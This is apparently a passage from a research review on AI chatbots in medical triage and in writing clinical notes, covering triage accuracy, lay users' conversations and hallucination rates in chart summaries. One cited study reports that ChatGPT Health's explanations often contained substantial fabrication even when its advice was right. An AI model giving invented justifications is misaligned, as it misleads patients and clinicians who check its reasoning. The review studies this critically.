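The ChatGPT Health column covers 16 variants of each vignette, and the other columns cover one variant, run twice on each model. Across all 60 vignettes, the format mattered much less. The six models were right in 82% of responses in the original format, 79% in free text and 84% with patient wording and one letter.

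### Why free text scored worse

The free-text answers often gave conditional advice. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically recommended checking glucose and ketones immediately, getting seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. Someone with type 1 diabetes usually has a glucose meter, so this advice is reasonable. But the two scoring models were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions. They often treated "get seen today" as the main recommendation and recorded it as C.

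The four-letter scale has no letter for seeing a doctor the same day. C means a doctor should see the patient within 24–48 hours, and D means going to the emergency department now. The scoring models gave a C to every free-text answer they marked as under-triage, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe these answers as same-day recommendations. The 50% figure therefore makes the advice look more dangerous than it was.

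When the models had to answer the same ketoacidosis message with one letter, they chose D every time. They generated a separate response for each format, so requiring a letter may have changed their advice as well as how it was scored. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate these two effects. Showing patients the free-text answers and asking what they would do next could separate them. A nauseated patient at two in the morning might follow the whole plan, or might stop reading at "get seen today" and wait for the clinic to open.

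In the first asthma test, by contrast, forcing the models to answer with a letter made them look worse. Their free-text answers recommended emergency care unconditionally, so the scoring models had no condition to ignore. It is less clear why three of the models chose a less urgent letter for the same patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite related work on smaller models, in which features linked to medical content were active while the model read the case but inactive when it chose the letter. This might explain the result, but researchers cannot inspect the commercial models in the asthma test in the same way.

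The models also did not do well on the symptoms-only asthma case in any format. They may share a weakness, or D may not be the only defensible answer. The three Mount Sinai physicians had agreed on D, but the physician who checked the free-text scoring, a co-author with emergency experience, did not agree that the answer had to be D. This physician rated 20 of 23 answers as safe in a sample chosen to be difficult.

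The replication also contains some evidence against ChatGPT Health. In the original format, all six models sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department in both runs, while ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16 variants. In the one variant both studies tested, ChatGPT Health chose C. The prompt was identical, so the format cannot explain this difference. ChatGPT Health may have done worse because it ran on a smaller model, or because of instructions OpenAI built into the product.

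The main replication used only the plain variants, so it also left out the friend's opinion, which can greatly change some models' recommendations. In a smaller test on the original prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for symptoms-only ketoacidosis in all 8 variants without a friend's opinion but in only 1 of the 8 with one. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16.

Better instructions may help some models, but the same instructions did not work well for all of them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried a longer prompt, in which they told the model to act as an experienced clinician and to consider the seriousness of the condition separately from how soon the patient must be seen. With this prompt, GPT-5.3 Instant was right in 90% of cases, the best result in the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in only 67%, down from 82% when it only had to choose a letter. Small differences mean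 little because each model answered each case once, but a 15-point drop is large enough to take seriously.

### Psychiatric emergencies

Laboratory results help less in judging how urgent a psychiatric case is, because urgency depends mostly on what people report and how they have been behaving. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 2026) tested 15 models on 112 vignettes in March and April 2026. They used a similar four-letter scale, on which B meant an assessment within a week.

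In 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), the models under-triaged the case, always by choosing C. Seven models caught every vignette that at least three quarters of the clinicians rated as an emergency, while Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model from Meta, caught 69% of them.

When the models missed an emergency, their explanations often resembled those ChatGPT Health gave in the asthma case. In one vignette, a severely depressed single parent was no longer adequately feeding or supervising three young children. One model chose C because the parent did not intend self-harm. It had identified the danger, as ChatGPT Health had identified the carbon dioxide, but gave too much weight to the absence of a better-known warning sign.

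Of the models' 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than the case needed. Accuracy was lowest for level B, at 20%, whereas ChatGPT Health had been most accurate in the middle of the scale. Clinicians agreed with each other less about the middle levels, so some of these errors may reflect uncertainty about the right answer.

The models mostly put the cases in a sensible order of urgency but set the thresholds between the letters too low. The researchers worked out a correction for each model, such as treating some of its Cs as Bs, and applied it to new messages about the same patients. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and the models caught as many emergencies as before. Only a test on new patients would show whether such a correction works more generally.

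Removing the letters made little difference here. The models caught 96% of emergencies when they gave a one-sentence recommendation that included the timing of any medical assessment, and 94% when they answered with letters. This seems to conflict with the free-text result for asthma and ketoacidosis, but one sentence that includes a time leaves little room for conditional advice.

The messages were unusually complete. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them from vignettes that GPT-5.4 had written, and their median length was 564 words, probably far more than most people in a crisis would type. Three of the researchers work for Microsoft as employees or contractors. Microsoft makes a competing health chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings, but none of the 15 models was Microsoft's.

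### Stated confidence was no help

In the psychiatric test, the models gave a high confidence rating in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. A hurried reader who double-checked only the answers without a high rating would have missed all 23 errors.

ChatGPT Health gave a percentage instead, but this was hardly more useful. According to the peer review file, its average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. That small gap seems to reflect differences in difficulty between cases, because confidence did not predict which responses to the same vignette were right.

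A chatbot's confidence rating is generated text like the rest of its answer, not a direct readout of the model's token probabilities. A high confidence rating beside a wrong triage answer could do harm if it persuades a worried reader to stop checking.

### OpenAI's response and later tests

Medical Economics reported that an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but argued that the Mount Sinai test did not reflect typical use. The spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their vignettes were clear and well organized, so the product is unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages that real users send.

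OpenAI's objection is strongest for the vignettes without test results, where asking about glucose or a strep test could determine the right advice. It is much weaker for the asthma patient, because the prompt already gave oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak flow, and a follow-up question could add little. ChatGPT Health still chose C in 13 of 16 responses to that case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the model can ask questions and receives scripted answers before giving advice. This would be a fairer test of the models, but it would still leave out how real users misunderstand or omit things, which the next case examines.

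Later tests of other products had mixed results. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the same 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a medical product for clinicians. It under-triaged 12.5% of emergency responses, but none when the prompt included test results. It over-triaged 68% of nonurgent responses, about as many as ChatGPT Health, and a friend's opinion had no significant effect. In 65 responses it declined to choose a letter, always for less urgent cases without test results. Two of the researchers had also worked on the Mount Sinai study, and the emergencies were the same two conditions, so the comparison rests on similarly narrow evidence.

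*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared newer models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The cases differ from Mount Sinai's asthma vignettes, so ChatGPT's lower rate does not show that OpenAI has fixed the error seen with those vignettes.

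In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT Health was the most accurate system in their triage test, at 84.6%, but that 69.2% of its explanations contained substantial fabrication. If that finding holds up, a reader who checks the advice by reading the explanation could be misled even when the advice is right.

None of these tests repeats the 960 prompts on a newer version of ChatGPT Health, so the Mount Sinai results describe the product as it was in January 2026. The 52% figure is a poor guide to how often it misses emergencies, but the failure on asthma with test results and the unreliable crisis banner are harder to dismiss. The researchers counted the banner's appearances directly instead of inferring them from a letter. The form-like prompt may have affected when the banner appeared, and the replication could not check this because it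 did not use ChatGPT Health. The Mount Sinai team has published its prompts, so OpenAI could rerun the 224 suicide-related ones on the current version and publish the counts.

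## Members of the public asking a chatbot what to do

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use a chatbot's advice, which the ChatGPT Health test and its replication did not. It asked 1,298 UK adults what they would do in medical scenarios, with or without a chatbot's help. On their own, the chatbots were good at naming the likely illness. But people who used them were worse at naming it than people who looked things up in their usual way, and no better at choosing where to go for care.

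### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, choosing from self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions each scenario might point to. Any condition on their combined list counted as relevant.

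The scenarios addressed the participant as "you" and gave more detail than necessary, such as diet, lifestyle and old illnesses. Participants therefore had to decide what to mention, as a patient would.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before answering). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Everyone was asked which service they needed and which medical conditions led them to that choice. Each person worked through at most two scenarios, and the team collected 600 answers per group between August and October 2024.

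### Where the right answer was lost

The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and searched the conversations for the conditions the models had mentioned. These two checks make it possible to trace whether the right answer got from the model to the user.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
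| User's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

GPT-4o gave the right answer less often when talking to a person than when working alone, a drop of 29 percentage points. People's final answers were right less often still, by at least another 31 points. The two losses were about equally large, so fixing only one would leave many users without the right answer.

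The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, but still did so in less than half of their answers. They were also more likely to name one of the serious conditions the doctors flagged. The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Overall, 43% of these answers were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and all four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the scenario needed.

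The 94.7% may somewhat overstate GPT-4o's accuracy. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that names several conditions has several chances to be right. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring rule can't explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users, because it applied to both groups.

The actual explanation is less clear. The scenarios described common conditions, and the doctors drafted them from British clinical guidance, so the NHS website may have suited the task unusually well. A web page on gallstones also lists the typical symptoms, which the reader can compare with the scenario, whereas a chatbot's answer depends much more on what the user typed.

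### What users left out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the user later mentioned more symptoms, either unprompted or because the model asked. Thirty conversations are too few for a precise rate, but they are consistent with the drop from 94.7% to 65.7%.

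The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, describes one such conversation. A participant reported "severe stomach pains" that had lasted an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The participant had left out the scenario's details about where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, which would probably have pointed the model to gallstones.

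GPT-4o gave very different advice to two people with the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Both described a bad headache, a stiff neck and pain or discomfort from light. When one called it "a terrible headache", GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark, quiet room and ordinary painkillers. The other wrote "I have suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and asked what to do. GPT-4o told that person to go to an emergency department or call an ambulance, and named meningitis and brain haemorrhage as possible causes. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* notes that the first recommendation could kill a patient.

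Bean told the New York Times that "very small words make very big differences". But "suddenly" is important to a doctor, because a severe headache that starts abruptly is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The first user left out the sudden onset, a decisive fact, so the two messages differed in more than emphasis.

GPT-4o still gave that user dangerous advice. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is enough to make a doctor worry about meningitis, however it began. A doctor would also have asked when it began, and if GPT-4o had asked, it could have given the same advice in both conversations. Chance may have contributed too, since models can answer the same message differently. Sending each message many times would show how much the advice varies by chance.

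Some errors came entirely from the models. In two conversations, a model gave a correct suggestion first, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused its reply on a stray term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended that a user in Britain call an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

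### Choosing among the suggestions

The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

This isn't surprising, because choosing between two diagnoses takes the kind of knowledge the users wanted from the chatbot. The answers seem to have given them little else to help them choose. Two of the users whose transcripts the team read appeared to judge the model as they would a person. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but the triage tests showed that a model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether it is right.

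Some users handled the models better. One seems to have deliberately held back a symptom, then used it to test the model's suggestions. Others noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it. But other users made things harder by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which invite a yes or no about one explanation and leave out the alternatives.

A shorter list would help only if it included the right condition, and in urgent cases the exact diagnosis matters less than knowing where to go. If a chatbot began by telling someone with the worst headache of their life to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department, they wouldn't have to choose between meningitis and a haemorrhage, which both require emergency care.

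### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Developers often cite scores on medical exam questions as evidence that a model is ready for use. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used set drawn from licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Across scenarios, the two scores were largely unrelated.

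Some of that mismatch is noise, because MedQA had only six matching questions for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage. But a mismatch is also to be expected, because the writer of an exam question has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in medical language. The question therefore skips the step where 16 of the 30 users went wrong, and nobody has to act on the answer.

Simulated patients did much better than the real participants. The team repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in the participant's place, giving it a scenario, telling it to play a patient without medical knowledge, and letting it consult each of the three models. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time.

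The simulation was too optimistic by different amounts in different scenarios, so a developer could not correct its results with a fixed adjustment. When simulated users of GPT-4o did 10 points better at choosing care in one scenario than in another, real users did only about 3 points better, and that estimate was rough. Simulated and real users' scores for naming conditions showed no relationship. The simulated users also behaved too much alike. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care, whereas real users given the same scenario varied.

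A simulated patient has the whole scenario in its prompt, whereas a real person may get bored, forget a detail or assume that a symptom such as a stiff neck is harmless. The simulated patient also writes the kind of complete sentences that models handle well. Developers could instruct it to be vaguer, but they would first need to study what real people leave out.

### Cases revealed in stages

The Oxford results combine the user's failures with the model's. Researchers can isolate the model's failures by writing the case themselves and revealing it gradually, so that no information is missing because a user left it out.

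*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 published teaching cases. Each model first received the patient's history and had to select every plausible diagnosis, a list doctors call a differential diagnosis. It then received examination findings and test results and answered questions about further tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the information, but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

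The second figure sounds worse than it is because an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that found five of six plausible diagnoses failed. On the study's measure of accuracy, which appears to give partial credit, models scored about 21 percentage points lower on the differential than on the final diagnosis. That gap is large, but it doesn't mean the models were wrong four times in five.

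Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. Their scoring can't show this, because a model could fail by listing too many diagnoses as well as too few. They also didn't test doctors on the same questions, and some doctors would probably miss an option too. They ran the models with their optional reasoning settings off.

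Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested more directly whether models settle on an answer too early. They gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, transcripts of a nurse interviewing a patient in an emergency department. Each model rated the urgency from 1 to 5 after the opening exchange, in which the patient states the main complaint, and at four later points up to the end of the interview. Language models generated 425 of the transcripts from hospital records, and emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

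The researchers scored the ratings with a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, 0 is the level expected by chance, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given a complete written record. They scored lower on the transcripts at every point in the interview, and their scores did not improve significantly as they received more of it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored worse at later points than after the opening exchange.

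Srirag and colleagues deleted different parts of the interview to find out which part the models relied on. Deleting later exchanges hardly changed the scores. Deleting the opening exchange changed them at every later point, and the scores recovered when the researchers put it back at the end. This reliance on the opening is a form of anchoring, and it was much stronger in some models than in others, with the immediate change in scores ranging from 0.02 to 0.21.

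When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 for warning signs later in the transcript, both models found them, and found more in the urgent cases. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct rating fell as the interview went on, by a factor of roughly two to six on average.

Three emergency clinicians rated 50 of the generated conversations and could choose when to commit to an answer. They usually waited until late in the interview and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. Most models committed about a quarter or half of the way through, and the best of them scored 0.295. Turning on the models' reasoning modes generally didn't help. This weakens one possible explanation for the poor results that Rao and colleagues reported, although the tasks differ.

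The size of that gap probably depends on the test. The conversations contained similar numbers of patients at each urgency level, but the models mostly assigned levels 2 and 3. This would cause fewer errors in a real department, where middle levels are more common. Software also built each conversation around a known rating, so the clues may have been easier for clinicians to read than those in a real interview.

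In CARE-BENCH, the staged test by Hua and colleagues described earlier, models given a short instruction to be safe and brief were right in 58% of all public test rounds but in 74% of the final rounds, when the patient had disclosed everything. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that more information doesn't help. Much of the difference may arise because the right response in early rounds was often to ask a question, which models rarely did. Without the instruction, they asked for more information in only 19% of the rounds that called for it. The CARE-BENCH models also received the patient's information as one message, with no nurse's questions in between, which may be easier to use than a transcript.

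If a user doesn't mention the decisive symptom until the sixth message, the model may already have given advice, and the first complaint may still outweigh that symptom in its later answers.

### Older models and healthy participants

In response to the Oxford study, an OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had retired the version tested, and that current models are significantly better at health questions and make fewer errors in urgent situations. Its evidence for these improvements was internal company data. All three models in the study date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones would probably score higher on medical benchmarks.

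Given the full scenario, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of attempts, so a model with perfect medical knowledge could add only about five percentage points. Most of the accuracy was lost when people used the model, so a newer one would have to get more information from users and give them clearer explanations. It would have more room to improve in choosing the level of care, which GPT-4o alone got wrong about a third of the time.

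Another objection is that the participants were neither ill nor frightened. Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford that evaluates medical AI, pointed out that people may talk differently to a chatbot about their own health than about an invented case. Bean and colleagues also say their design left out the urgency and stress of a real emergency.

This could bias the result in either direction. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts and has more reason to keep typing than a volunteer paid £2.25. But the volunteers had a clear written description they could reread. A person in pain has to put the account together from memory, and the evidence on working memory suggests that fear and exhaustion would make this harder. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, because those participants weren't ill either.

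### Asking before advising

Doctors take a history instead of expecting patients to know which details matter. They ask where it hurts, when it started, what makes it worse and which other illnesses the patient has. Bean argues that chatbots should do the same rather than leave users to write the perfect question.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people with real symptoms. The researchers, most of them at Google, recruited Fitbit app users in the United States between June 2025 and April 2026 and randomly assigned them to one of five versions of a chatbot. The basic version, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four gathered more information first. Two asked the standard questions medical students learn, and two let the model choose the questions.

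At the end, the chatbot listed possible diagnoses. Breda and colleagues counted a list as correct if its first five entries included the diagnosis the user later reported receiving from a clinician. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the basic one, and each was also more accurate individually. The standard questions led to a correct list in 77.5% of cases and the model's own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

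This is good evidence that an interview reduces the first of the two losses in the Oxford study. It does not address the second, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what users understood or did next. The Oxford participants struggled to choose from about two suggestions, and choosing from five could be harder. Breda and colleagues also measured diagnosis rather than urgency, and a list can include the right diagnosis without indicating that the user should go to hospital now.

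The sample has weaknesses too. Of the 13,917 people who completed a conversation, only 1,228 reported a clinician's diagnosis. Some already had the diagnosis when they started and may have described their symptoms in their doctor's words. This would raise the accuracy of all five versions, so it affects the 77.5% figure more than the comparison between versions.

About 40,000 people had enrolled, so nearly two thirds never finished a conversation. Many may have lost interest. But if long interviews drove away the sickest or most tired users, the people left in the interviewing groups would no longer match those in the basic group, and the method would fail the patients who most need it.

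Breda and colleagues also report that SymptomAI was more accurate than clinicians who read the same transcripts. Those clinicians couldn't ask questions of their own, so the result is weak evidence that a chatbot takes a better history than a doctor.

It is easy to get a chatbot to ask questions, but harder to get it to ask the right one. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four cases that open with vague, misspelled messages, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In July 2026 they tested these on current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with and without an instruction to ask a few questions before advising. The first reply included self-care advice in 9 of 12 conversations without the instruction and in none with it.

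The patient who was vomiting had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can lead to ketoacidosis. In a second round, the team used a simulated patient who revealed medical facts only when asked. Before the script made the patient mention the skipped insulin, diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it, even though the models given the instruction asked more questions first. In another case, a patient with a sore calf had recently taken a long car journey, which raises the risk of a blood clot. The journey came up in all six conversations.

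The instruction may be part of the problem. According to the team's summary, it told models to ask about age, location, severity, timing and danger signs, but did not list existing illnesses or regular medicines. One of the interviewing versions of SymptomAI always asked about existing risk factors. This may be safer than leaving the choice to the model, because a fixed question is asked whether or not the model identifies diabetes as a possibility. The study can't show whether it is safer, because the team ran only two of the four cases with the simulated patient, and Bean and colleagues found simulated patients to be poor stand-ins for real ones.

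OpenAI's spokesperson said that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely than the earlier version to ask a follow-up question. If so, that is progress, but the diabetes case shows that the position of questions matters as well as their number. In ChatGPT's reply to the food-poisoning message, which Hua and colleagues collected separately, the question about major medical conditions came at the end, as did the questions in the reply about dizziness.

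Patients could also learn to give chatbots more information without being asked. Flashman, in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues for teaching the public how to use these tools. A simple rule, such as always stating your age, illnesses and medicines, might have helped the patient with diabetes. It would have helped the person with the headache less, because that person had to know that the speed of its onset mattered.

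In 10 of the 12 scripted conversations with the instruction, the model also wrote a short summary that the patient could read aloud to a nurse or doctor. It covered the symptoms, when they began and, where it applied, the missed insulin. No model wrote one without the instruction. Such a summary could help someone under pressure, but Hua and colleagues did not rate the summaries for accuracy. If the chatbot never asked about diabetes, the nurse would hear a clear summary that wrongly pointed to a stomach bug.

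## Clinical notes and chart summaries written by AI

Hospitals now use generative AI to summarize patients' records and to draft many of the notes in them. The people who read these summaries and notes are often in a hurry, and some have never met the patient. Even a short, clear summary can mislead the next clinician if it omits something important, such as the patient's diabetes.

### One fact in eight

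About 42% of US hospitals use EHR software from Epic, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, a built-in Epic tool that summarizes a patient's notes, across the seven hospitals of the Mount Sinai health system. They posted the results in August 2026 as a preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the study's main numbers.

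The tool wrote 706 summaries. To count hallucinations, the researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into single facts, so "she has diabetes and takes metformin" would count as two. They developed the detector on 30 summaries and tested it on five others, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 facts. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinations. The average summary contained about 60 facts, of which about seven were flagged.

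The detector and the physicians disagreed on nine of the 295 facts. If the detector erred equally often elsewhere, the true rate would be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms, or nearer 15% if all nine were misses. The real uncertainty is wider than this range because five summaries are a very small sample.

The hallucination rate counts a wrong date the same as an invented diagnosis, so it doesn't measure how many patients are at risk. Yesil Science calls the flagged facts "fabricated", which is too strong, because a real test result listed under the wrong date also lacks support in the record.

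On average, the tool used 5.8% of the available notes, or 29 notes for a patient with 500. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking. Some of this selection may be sensible, because hospital notes often repeat each other and recent notes usually matter more than old ones. But the hallucination rate doesn't measure whether the unused notes included a drug allergy or a treatment that had already failed.

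The summaries also varied from one run to the next. When the tool summarized the same case twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. If the record had not changed between runs, a day doctor and a night doctor could still have read different accounts of the same patient.

Nearly all the clinicians surveyed (97.8%) found the tool easy to use, but fewer than half used it frequently or expected it to make them more efficient. The survey also found that 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. That share looks worryingly high given that the average summary had seven flagged facts, though Yesil Science interprets it as a sign of distrust.

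### Per fact, per sentence or per note

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, report a much lower hallucination rate of 1.47% (191 of 12,999 sentences). They used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of mock GP consultations, and varied the prompts and other steps over 18 experiments with 25 notes each. Two doctors checked every note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors judged 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44%) to be major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

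All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes an ambient scribe, and they started from the prompts in its product. They therefore had an interest in finding a low error rate, but they also published the experiments that went badly.

One study counted facts and the other counted sentences, so the two percentages are in different units and don't show that the Mount Sinai tool was eight times worse.

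| | Chart summaries (Bodanki and colleagues) | Consultation notes (Asgari and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One fact | One sentence |
| Units with a hallucination | 11.79% | 1.47% |
| Average units per document | 60 | 29 |
| Average number of hallucinated units per document | 7.1 | 0.42 |
| Documents with at least one, if errors were independent | Over 99% | 35% |

The last row assumes that each sentence independently has a 98.53% chance of being free of hallucinations. A 29-sentence note then has about a 65% chance (0.9853^29) of containing none, so about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The real shares are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same documents. A company could truthfully describe the same notes as 98.5% accurate per sentence or as having a hallucination in up to about a third of cases.

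Converting both studies' error rates to the same unit would make the gap wider. If a sentence in the chart summaries contained three facts, and each had an 11.79% chance of being wrong, about 31% of sentences would contain an error, against 1.47% in the consultation notes. But neither rate is a good estimate for the other task, because GPT-4 had one short conversation to write up, whereas the Mount Sinai tool had to work from a whole hospital record.

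Asgari and colleagues also report an omission rate of 3.45%, which uses yet another denominator. They divided 1,712 omitted sentences by all 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, including greetings and small talk. If only half of those sentences were medically relevant, the notes left out about 7% of the relevant ones.

The researchers stress that a larger share of hallucinations than of omissions were major (44% against 17%). But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. If both were spread over the notes in the same way, a patient in this test was over three times as likely to be affected by a major omission as by a major hallucination.

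The averages also don't show how much the results differed between prompts. In one experiment, the model had to list the facts in the transcript before writing the note, and the 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 under an otherwise similar prompt. In another series, revising the instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to none. The team mostly refined the prompts on the same consultations it used to score them, so some of those errors would probably return with new patients.

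### How an error gets into the record

An ambient scribe first transcribes speech, and it can mishear drug names. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a cardiology clinic that used a scribe in Dutch, reports two examples. Pantoprazole, a stomach drug, became "plantenzorg", which means plant care. Nebivolol, a heart drug, became a statement that the patient "reports no fun". Any reader would notice the first mistake, but the second is more dangerous because it could pass for a symptom of depression and the drug is missing from the note. Some patients may be more exposed to such errors than others. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) lists racial and dialect disparities in speech recognition among the open questions about scribes.

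A tool that summarizes charts has to choose what to include from a long written record. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital physicians used software built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft summaries of patients' stays. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, many of the items missing from the summaries were events that happened after the software produced its overnight draft, or laboratory results stored outside the notes. A better model would still have missed these because the software never received the information. The model had been given other missing details but did not treat them as important.

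The model also makes errors when it writes the text. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues tested, 43% of hallucinations were fabrications and 30% were negations, which reversed something said in the consultation. Most negations were in the plan, the part of a note that sets out what colleagues and patients should do next. A model can also attribute a true statement to the wrong person. After one patient talked about their cancer history, the cardiologists found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in the draft.

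When a clinician signs a note with an error in it, the error becomes source material for the next summary. A Mount Sinai experiment suggests that models often fail to catch such errors. *Healthcare AI repeats lies*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that researchers added one false recommendation to real discharge summaries (the documents that hospitals write when patients leave) and gave the summaries to nine models. Several models treated it as real medical guidance. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, told HIT Consultant (2026) that the wording of a claim influences these models more than its accuracy does.

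A summarizer arguably should repeat what the record contains, since a tool that silently corrected it would be dangerous too. But a hallucination detector that compares each fact with the chart will count an old error as supported once someone has signed the note containing it, so the rates above cover only new errors. Copied errors may be harder to catch, because a careful reader who looks up the source will find the same mistake there.

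### What the reader cannot see

Omissions are harder to notice than hallucinations because they leave the reader no sentence to check. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, therefore recommend comparing a draft with its source instead of judging whether it sounds plausible.

Checking a note for omissions takes much longer than checking it for hallucinations. In the GPT-4 experiments, the notes averaged 29 sentences and the conversations behind them averaged 110. A reader can look for hallucinations by checking the 29 sentences in the note, but finding omissions requires going through all 110 and deciding whether each one mattered and whether the note includes it. With a hospital chart, this would mean reading all the notes that the tool left out, which would leave little point in having a summary.

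A doctor who signs a note right after the visit can partly rely on memory instead of doing this work, because she was there and may notice that the note doesn't mention the missed blood thinner. Memory helps much less at the end of a day with twenty patients, and it doesn't help a GP who receives a discharge summary for a hospital stay he knows nothing about. So the same omission is more dangerous in a discharge summary than in a visit note, even though clinicians may check both in the same way.

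Notes written by clinicians also contain errors and omissions. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

Studies comparing AI and physician discharge summaries have produced conflicting results. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a blinded test of 100 summaries in which reviewers rated the two versions similarly for quality but found more errors in the AI versions, mostly omissions. UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases* reports that reviewers at Stony Brook University preferred the AI version for 95% of 60 hospital stays and found fewer omissions in it. Those stays lasted 7 to 21 days. Long stays give a tired doctor more to leave out, so AI may have its largest advantage there. The Stony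 Brook team also designed its system with clinicians around what doctors need after discharge, so the difference between the results may come from the software.

### Relief for tired clinicians

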